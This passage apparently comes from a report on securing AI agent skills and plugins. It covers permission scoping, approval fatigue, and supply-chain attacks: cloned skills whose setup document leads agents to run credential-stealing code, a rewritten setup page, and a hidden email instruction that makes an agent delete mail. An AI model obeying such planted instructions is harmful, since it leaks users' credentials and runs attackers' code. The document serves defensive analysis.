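For some online services, the host can calculate which permissions a plan needs. Services that use OAuth divide access into scopes, each of which permits a set of operations, such as reading mail or deleting it. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses these scopes to limit what an agent can do.

MiniScope starts by arranging a service's scopes in a hierarchy. If everything scope A permits is also permitted by scope B, A goes below B. The agent then submits a plan listing the operations it intends to use, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all:

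minimise Σ cost(*v*) × *x*(*v*)

Here *x*(*v*) is 1 if the set includes scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and each scope is weighted by the number of operations it permits. Taking the narrowest scope for each operation doesn't always give the smallest total, because different scopes can permit the same operation. In Google Calendar, there is more than one way to permit 24 of the 37 operations.

If the plan needs scopes that the agent doesn't have, MiniScope prompts the user, who can refuse or allow them once, for the session or always. It then checks every call and adds the user's real credentials only to permitted ones. In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to answer an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete the message afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope requests permission to delete mail. The user, who asked only for a reply, can see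 that something is wrong.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by a language model. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. When language models chose the scopes instead, commercial models found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time and open-source models 20% to 34%.

They also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 operations but needed only 32. It could modify and delete emails, although it was described in ChatGPT as read-only. These findings date from December 2025, so the companies may have changed the connectors since.

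MiniScope can't check whether the agent's plan is good. Like SkillGuard, it can't stop an attack that uses only permissions the user has already granted.

Sometimes there is no single smallest grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of reading information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One sufficient scope permits 286 operations across 10 services, including some that change data. Another is read-only but permits 565 operations across 27 services. MiniScope's cost rule would choose the first, but someone worried about damaged data might sensibly prefer the read-only scope.

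Xu found this problem in about 30% to 33% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, but in only 3.2% of comparable Google tasks. The tasks came from the structure of each company's permission tables, so agents may face the problem at different rates in practice.

Xu also gave six leading models lists of possible grants, some larger than necessary. The models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, which suggests that models do much better when the host lists the options than when they have to infer them, as they had to in FORTIS. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. For BigQuery, the approver could then choose between a scope that can change data and one that reaches more services.

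### Examination before a skill runs unattended

A task may need an action that the skill can't be trusted to carry out properly. Metere proposes that hosts ask a person about fewer actions as the evidence about a skill improves. The proposal has four levels:

| Level | Evidence | Declared actions that the host can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | A person must approve each one |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its declared permissions | They run without a person's approval |
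| Tested | The skill has also passed a test in which agents try to do damage | They run without approval, and the host stops the session if its log doesn't match what changed |
| Formal | A machine-checkable proof shows that the skill stays within its permissions | Same as tested |

The operator sets the level before a session starts, and the agent can't raise it. Metere describes the formal level as aspirational. The proposal is inconsistent about actions a skill hasn't declared, because one passage has the host refuse them and another lets an approver decide. Refusal is the better rule under default-deny.

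Reversible actions run without a prompt at every level, because the host can restore the earlier state by itself. Sending an email is irreversible, and so is deleting a file from a server the host doesn't control. Creating a draft claim also counts as irreversible, because the draft is on Ledger's server. An unverified expense-upload would therefore need approval for each of the month's 60 claims, even though the user could easily delete a bad draft. A host would do better to distinguish drafts from payments and ask about the drafts in one batch.

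Oversight drops most at the declared level, where one signer's examination is enough to remove the prompts. Relying on that examination may be reasonable for draft claims, but it is weak evidence for letting a skill make payments or run a shell unattended.

The tested level provides less assurance than its name implies, because the host compares its log with the actual changes only by type of action and target. If the user approved a €50 claim and the skill wrote €500 to the same claim, the log and the change would still match. Metere acknowledges this limit and adds that the check can't detect a skill that reads private data and leaks it through a hidden route.

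In 27,000 simulated runs, the check caught every fault Metere inserted and raised no false alarms. But those faults were the kinds of mismatch it was designed to detect, so the result is weak evidence that a skill that passes is safe. Metere, the proposal's only author, works for a company called Enclawed and based the design on the company's software. The levels are still a useful way to organise evidence, but nobody has shown that they prevent harm in ordinary use.

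A marketplace scan is easier to obtain than an expert review or a test. However, scanners miss many disguised malicious skills, so a clean result is a poor reason to grant wider access. In Wu and colleagues' test, six scanners found between 14 and 86 of the 100 over-privileged skills. The test is a little unfair to the scanners, since most of them look for malicious skills rather than actions that exceed a particular request.

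Wu and colleagues' results suggest that automated checks work better when they observe a skill in a sandbox than when they only read its files. When the researchers replaced the paired runs with a model's judgement of the files, SkillScope found 82 of the 100 skills instead of 95, and false alarms rose from six to 25. But a sandbox shows only what a skill does during the test, and the researchers found it hard to create realistic tests for skills that log in to outside services. To test expense-upload properly, a reviewer would need a practice account with Ledger and a varied set of claims.

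### Approval by habit

Many hosts leave the final decision to the user, who may approve most requests without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In another post, Anthropic puts the figure at roughly 93% and says people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 99 of every 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%. Anthropic says that most of the prompts probably involve safe, routine commands.

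Tests with dangerous commands are more informative. According to a blog post by Hyrax, people testing Claude Code's permission prompts stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline during the session.

Automated approval comes out well ahead in these figures, but they are second-hand, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its classifier works. The testers may also have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Even if the figures are accurate, the classifier let through 116 dangerous commands. Anthropic acknowledges that any such defence will sometimes miss an attack.

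Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans more carefully than individual prompts. That is plausible, though people may reject a plan because they want the work done differently. A host could still apply this finding by showing the user what a skill would do with its new access before the work begins.

Another solution is to ask less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The figure doesn't show that people answered the remaining prompts more carefully, but the sandbox's limits apply even when people answer carelessly.

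Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that someone has to configure each new capability, so organisations need to decide who can approve which requests.

### Users, administrators and automated approval

| Who or what decides | Main strength | Main weakness | Suitable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Knows what they asked for | May not understand technical effects, and tires of prompts | Payees, recipients and amounts |
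| Administrator | Knows the organisation's data and rules | Doesn't see each task | Shells, credentials, new domains and the upper limit on access |
| Written rule | Gives the same answer every time | Can't handle cases nobody anticipated | Routine requests and absolute refusals |
| Classifier | Can consider the context, and doesn't tire | Misses some dangerous actions | Low-harm actions within the administrator's limits |

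These approvers work best together. An administrator could allow expense-upload to contact Ledger's server, a written rule could limit the component to draft claims, and the user could check the payees and totals. This division would spare the user from having to judge whether a domain was safe and the administrator from having to know which hotel an employee had stayed in.

Metere would let an operator choose a person, a written policy or a remote service to make decisions, or have the host refuse everything. If the chosen person doesn't answer in time, the host refuses the request. A written policy has to be in a file that the model can't reach.

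The host should also write the approval request itself. If the skill's text can influence the wording, a malicious publisher could describe an upload of private files as a routine update. The approver needs to see the actual domain, data and operation, along with the task that supposedly requires them.

An agent's choice of permission can determine who has to approve it. In one part of Microsoft Graph, Xu found 148 pairs of minimal grants in which only one grant required an administrator's consent. An agent that could choose between them could avoid the administrator by requesting the grant that didn't require consent, even if it carried different risks. The host can prevent this by sending both options to the administrator.

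Organisations should also check whether their approvals block too much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

### A decision procedure

No study has tested a complete procedure for these requests, but the evidence supports taking the steps in roughly this order:

1. Identify the task that needs the access, then run it with the access blocked. If the task still succeeds, refuse.
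2. Look for a narrower way to do the task. If no option is clearly smallest, show the approver the alternatives.
3. Consider the new permission together with everything the component and the session can already do. If the combination is dangerous, restrict it, move the component to a separate session or refuse.
4. Match the evidence to the possible harm. A stated reason may be enough for a small change that the host can undo. For private data, credentials or irreversible actions, someone other than the publisher should examine the component and observe it in a sandbox.
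5. Send the request to whoever is responsible for the data or account at risk.
6. Grant only what the evidence supports, enforce it outside the model and record the reason.

Suppose a new version of expense-upload requests access to a second host, `rates.example`, which provides exchange rates. With that host blocked, 55 of the month's 60 reports upload normally, but the other five, which are in foreign currencies, fail. The skill therefore needs exchange rates, but only for some reports.

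The narrowest solution would be for the host to download the month's rates into a folder the skill can read. The skill could then convert the claims without a new connection. If `rates.example` provides only one rate at a time, the skill needs some access to it.

With an unrestricted connection, a hidden instruction in a receipt could lead the skill to send part of a report to `rates.example`. The host can prevent most such leaks by allowing only requests that contain one date and one currency code. The rate service would still learn which currencies the company's employees had used on which days, and the company might reasonably object.

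Ledger's verified identity doesn't help much here because it doesn't show who runs `rates.example`. A reviewer should read the changes to `upload.py` and run the new version on sample reports, including some in foreign currencies and one with a hidden instruction in a receipt. The reviewer can then check that every request to `rates.example` contains only a date and a currency code. The returned rates are also untrusted, and a false one would change the value of a claim, so the host should show the user the original amount and the rate beside each converted total.

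On a company laptop, an administrator should approve the connection because the reports contain company data. On a personal computer, the user would have to decide. Either way, a written rule can then allow each lookup without another prompt. The relevant part of the profile would become:

```
network:   api.ledger.example, to create draft claims only
           rates.example, to look up one rate at a time,
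             sending only a date and a currency code
secret:    accounting token, added by the host
             for api.ledger.example only, never readable
```

If the new version had asked for permission to contact `metrics.example` to send usage statistics, the request would have failed at the first step, because all 60 reports would have uploaded with that host blocked.

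## Updates, expiry and revocation

Suppose an administrator reviewed version 1.4 of expense-upload and gave it access to the expenses folder, the accounting token and Ledger's server. That decision can turn out wrong months later even if nobody has edited the profile.

| What changes | Do the skill's own files change? |
|---|---|
| Ledger releases version 1.5 | Yes |
| A library that `upload.py` downloads gets a new version | No |
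| Someone rewrites a web page that the skill tells the agent to follow | No |
| Ledger's marketplace account changes hands | Not until the new owner releases something |

A host that watches only the skill's files would notice version 1.5 and miss the other changes.

### Skills that turned hostile after gaining installs

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that an attacker cloned some skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a name close to the real project's. The marketplace skills.sh, run by the cloud company Vercel, began counting installs of the clones in early July 2026. At first the skill files were exact copies of the originals. On 11 July the attacker added a setup document that led agents to download and run a program for stealing credentials. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and sent the agent to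 the setup document only when Paperclip needed installing.

By 2 August the skills together had more than 1.7 million installs. This isn't a count of users, because one person can install the same skill several times or install several of the skills, which often referred to one another. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the attack harmed. The skills were clean for only their first six days on the marketplace, so most of the installs probably came later. Anyone who installed one after 11 July never had a clean version, so a warning about changed files would not have helped them.

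The same attacker also published two Python packages, and other researchers caught each within two hours. The skills lasted three weeks and appeared on the marketplace's trending list. This is only one case, but it suggests that fewer people were watching skills than packages.

Orca Security showed that skills could pass a marketplace's security audits and still run an attacker's code on users' machines. In one demonstration, a skill became malicious through an update. According to AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026), users got no changelog or comparison of the old and new files.

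### A web page rewritten after review

The security company AIR ran a test in which a skill's behavior changed without any change to its files. The skill, brand-landingpage, was for building a web page with Google's design tool Stitch, and it instructed the agent to follow setup instructions at an address AIR controlled. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the address initially led to Google's real documentation, and the skill passed every scanner AIR tried. AIR then replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script, which sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

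Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, points out that an honest author could have written the skill's setup section for a new library. Its instructions to the agent were to treat the current documentation as authoritative, install whatever was missing and spare the user the details, and only the address it gave was wrong. Hoppe found that the file was still in its public repository on 23 September, three months after AIR published the test.

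AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News advises scepticism because nobody has confirmed the figure and AIR was launching its own skill marketplace. skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) shows 27,500 installs, which isn't directly comparable because AIR counted agents that ran its script.

Someone else can also take over an address that its owner has let lapse. *Partnering with Air*, by Sequoia Capital, an investor in AIR, describes 925 skills in use that relied on dead links. AIR registered the links and, by its own count, could then control what about 134,000 agents received. A remote MCP server creates the same problem even if no address lapses, because its operator can change what it returns without a commit or a review (Red Hat, 2026).

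### Pinned versions that agents didn't check

Marketplaces try to prevent unreviewed changes by pinning a plugin to one reviewed version, identified by a hash. In September 2026 AIR disclosed a flaw it called Plugin4Shell, which affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version but didn't check that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore deliver different code while the pin appeared intact.

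Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that the attack required no action from users. Claude Code and Codex updated plugins in the background by default, so the next time the marketplace changed the plugin's pinned version, the substituted code could reach people who had installed the plugin long before.

Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents, but Microsoft hadn't released a fix for Copilot when the flaw was disclosed. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its own site blocks the method, and the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. Google had deprecated Gemini CLI and told users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, so existing copies of Gemini CLI remain exposed. AIR has a commercial interest because it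 sells a marketplace that it says was unaffected, but the two vendors' fixes are good evidence that the flaw was real.

### Binding a grant to exact files

A grant tied to a digest protects the user only if the host calculates the digest from the files it received. The marketplace can't do this for the host, because the substitution happens on the user's machine. The host should repeat the check whenever it loads the component, because another program could have altered the files after installation.

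The digest also has to cover dependencies. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, nearly all the listings with dependencies left at least some of their versions unfixed. James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found that an MCP server fixed at one release had run with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks (Help Net Security, *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, 2026). Of its 69 packages, 23 had changed version, including the one for cryptography. The project supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, but the program that started the server ignored it.

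Corelight then froze five servers by installing each once from a lock file and turning off update checks. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list every time. So complete binding is practical, at least for a handful of servers. But it doesn't cover web pages or remote servers, and frozen code goes out of date. On the day Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions it would otherwise have downloaded.

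### Asking again when permissions widen

A host could install updates without a prompt as long as the new version needs no permissions beyond those in the old profile. For example, the host would install version 1.5 of expense-upload silently if it only corrected a spelling mistake, but would prompt the user if it needed access to a new domain, `rates.example`. Replacing one domain with another should also count as widening the profile, even though the number of domains stays the same.

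This removes many pointless prompts, but it would miss a hostile version 1.5 that used the same folder, token and server as version 1.4 to change a payee. The rule works better when the first grant was narrow. On a host with ambient authority, the cloned Paperclip skills needed no further permissions when they turned hostile. Under a default-deny profile, the new setup step would have needed permission to contact an unfamiliar domain, run a downloaded program and open the user's credential files, and the host could have stopped it at any of these points.

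### Expiry after time or disuse

An attacker who takes over a publisher gains the permissions granted to its components, including components that people have stopped using and forgotten. A host can limit this by ending elevated permissions on a fixed date or after a period of disuse, and by deleting any token it held for the component.

The idle limit should fit the work. Expense-upload runs once a month, so a 30-day limit would cut it off after every 31-day month, while 90 days would allow for a missed month. Shell access granted for one migration should expire when the migration ends. Hooks and local MCP servers may start with every session, so they would never be idle if the host counted each start as use. The host should count only tasks in which the user wanted the component.

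Expiry is most useful for removing grants that people no longer use. It does little to restrict a component in daily use, because users have to renew the grant when it runs out, and most will probably approve the renewal as readily as they approve other prompts.

### Blocking instructions from outside

A host could block a component from taking instructions from any page that someone, including the component's author, can edit later. This would have stopped AIR's test, but it would also break legitimate skills that send agents to current documentation.

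One alternative is to save the page when somebody reviews the skill, include it in the digest and give the agent that copy. The instructions then can't change unnoticed, though they will go out of date. Another is to let the agent read the live page in a session that can't install packages or run programs. The agent could still learn how a library works, but a rewritten page couldn't make it install anything.

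Neither approach fully solves the problem. A live page could still cause the agent to put false information in a document. A remote MCP server is harder to handle, because people use it to get answers that change. The host can only treat those answers as untrusted and limit what the agent may do after reading them.

### Disabling a component remotely

Vercel and GitHub removed the Paperclip clones within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. That prevented new installs from those sources, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that anyone who had already installed the skills had to delete them by hand.

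Copies elsewhere can also remain after a removal. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes FakeGit, a malware campaign with more than 600 listings on public AI registries. Some registries had copied the attackers' documentation, including the malicious download link.

A remote kill switch works only if the host checks a list of blocked components before loading anything and stops those already running. An attacker can evade a block on one digest by changing a character in the component, and a block on a publisher by opening another account, so the list needs both kinds of block. The operator also has to decide what the host does when it can't reach the list. If it loads components anyway, an attacker who can interrupt the connection can keep a blocked component running. If it refuses everything, an outage at the marketplace stops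 people's work. Refusing only components with elevated permissions seems a reasonable compromise.

Disabling a component doesn't recover what it has already stolen. Island, the company that investigated FakeGit, advises victims to revoke browser sessions and access tokens and change their passwords, because the malware takes live sessions. Revocation is easier if the host held the credentials and has a record of which ones the component could use.

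### Silent updates and delayed fixes

Updates are hardest to handle for components with access to a shell or private files, because installing an update immediately can let in an attacker, while waiting can leave a known flaw unpatched. Attackers have repeatedly exploited updates to trusted products since the Amazon Q takeover. According to Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*, malicious versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension were available through Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours in October 2026 and may have affected up to 5,000 users.

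A waiting period gives other people time to find such releases. The known cases suggest how long it would have to be.

| Hostile release | Time before discovery or removal | Would a one-day wait have helped? | Would a one-week wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Python packages by the Paperclip attacker | Under two hours each | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace | About 11 hours | Yes | Yes |
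| Amazon Q extension | Six days | No | Just |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | Three weeks | No | No |

Even a day's wait would therefore avoid some attacks, provided the host checks for warnings before installing the update. Discovery alone doesn't stop downloads. The two Python packages still recorded some on 26 July, well after researchers had found them. The table also leaves out undiscovered attacks, and including them would make waiting look less effective.

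Waiting to update can leave a security flaw unfixed, as Amazon Q also illustrates. After researchers found a flaw in it, ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reported AWS as saying that most customers would get the fix automatically. Those who blocked automatic updates had to upgrade themselves. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) advises turning off automatic updates where the agent doesn't fully verify them. That was sound advice for Plugin4Shell, but anyone who followed it on an old version of Claude Code or Codex also had to install the fix by hand.

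Hosts could let urgent fixes skip the wait if they could identify them, but publishers don't always say which updates are urgent. The company behind OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, fixed a critical flaw on 28 September 2026 without an advisory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026). The researchers who had found the flaw went public three weeks later, and until then users had no way to know that this update mattered more than any other. Hosts can't rely on a publisher's own "urgent" label either, because an attacker who controlled the publisher's account would use it too.

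A host can avoid some of this dilemma by managing a component's permissions separately from its code. If someone finds a serious flaw in expense-upload 1.4, the host can suspend its access to the folder and token while a reviewer reads version 1.5. Neither version can then leak the folder's contents or the token, though a few expense claims will be late. Suspending a component that manages a company's firewall, as some of the servers on Corelight's workstation did, could do real damage, so the company needs a reviewer who can respond within hours. Automatic updates are usually better for components with low-impact permissions, because a hostile release could do little with those permissions.

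### What marketplaces would have to record and do

Bouzoukas proposes that a marketplace should be able to answer four questions about any extension from its own records: what ran, what access it had at the time, what it changed and when it stopped. Beyond the signatures, minimal permissions and kill switch he calls for, its duties would include:

- stating in plain language what each extension can access and do
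- limiting risky actions by default, including rapid repetition
- giving users a readable history of what an extension did
- removing abusive extensions within a stated time and notifying the people affected

The limit on repetition would reduce the damage a hostile update could do before anyone noticed. For example, if an update made expense-upload hostile, it could create only 60 claims a month.

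The demand for records is hard to meet because the records are split between two parties. The marketplace has records of who published a version and when its files changed, but the host has records of what ran on the user's machine. To answer all four questions alone, the marketplace would have to collect activity logs from everyone's computers, which would compromise privacy and attract attackers. It would be better for the host to keep the activity log and for both to record the same digest, so that an investigator can match a run to a release. The host could also download the list of blocked components and notify the user itself, without telling the marketplace what is installed.

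Bouzoukas also wants marketplaces to publish two figures. Coverage is the share of extensions with verified publishers and clear access disclosures, and response is the time needed to disable and remove a bad extension. The response figure depends heavily on when the count starts. The Paperclip clones came down less than 12 hours after Zenity Labs' report, but 22 days after the hostile update. A marketplace should publish both intervals and say how long installed copies kept running.

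Much of the cost of this work now falls on the companies that use components and on outside researchers. According to AI Engineer (2026), the security team at the bank Nubank has a system for reviewing skills before its developers receive them. Lagermann says the MCP servers he maintains get a vulnerability review every night. A freelancer who uses three plugins can't do either kind of review, and will bear the loss if one of the plugins steals a password.

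Marketplaces should pay for work they can do once for everybody, such as recording digests, showing what changed between versions, scanning each release and maintaining the block list. They would probably pass some of the cost on to publishers or paying customers. Publishers would have to supply lock files and explain their updates. This is a modest burden for Ledger and a larger one for a hobbyist, so marketplaces should automate as much of it as they can. The organisation that owns the data still has to decide who may use it, and pay the reviewers who make that decision.

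Marketplaces have little reason to take on these costs if their competitors don't. Bouzoukas suggests that consumer protection agencies could require disclosures, activity records and removal notices, and that public bodies could refuse to buy agents unless the marketplaces involved can produce the necessary records. The purchasing requirement could start sooner because it needs no new law, but it would directly affect only marketplaces that serve public bodies.
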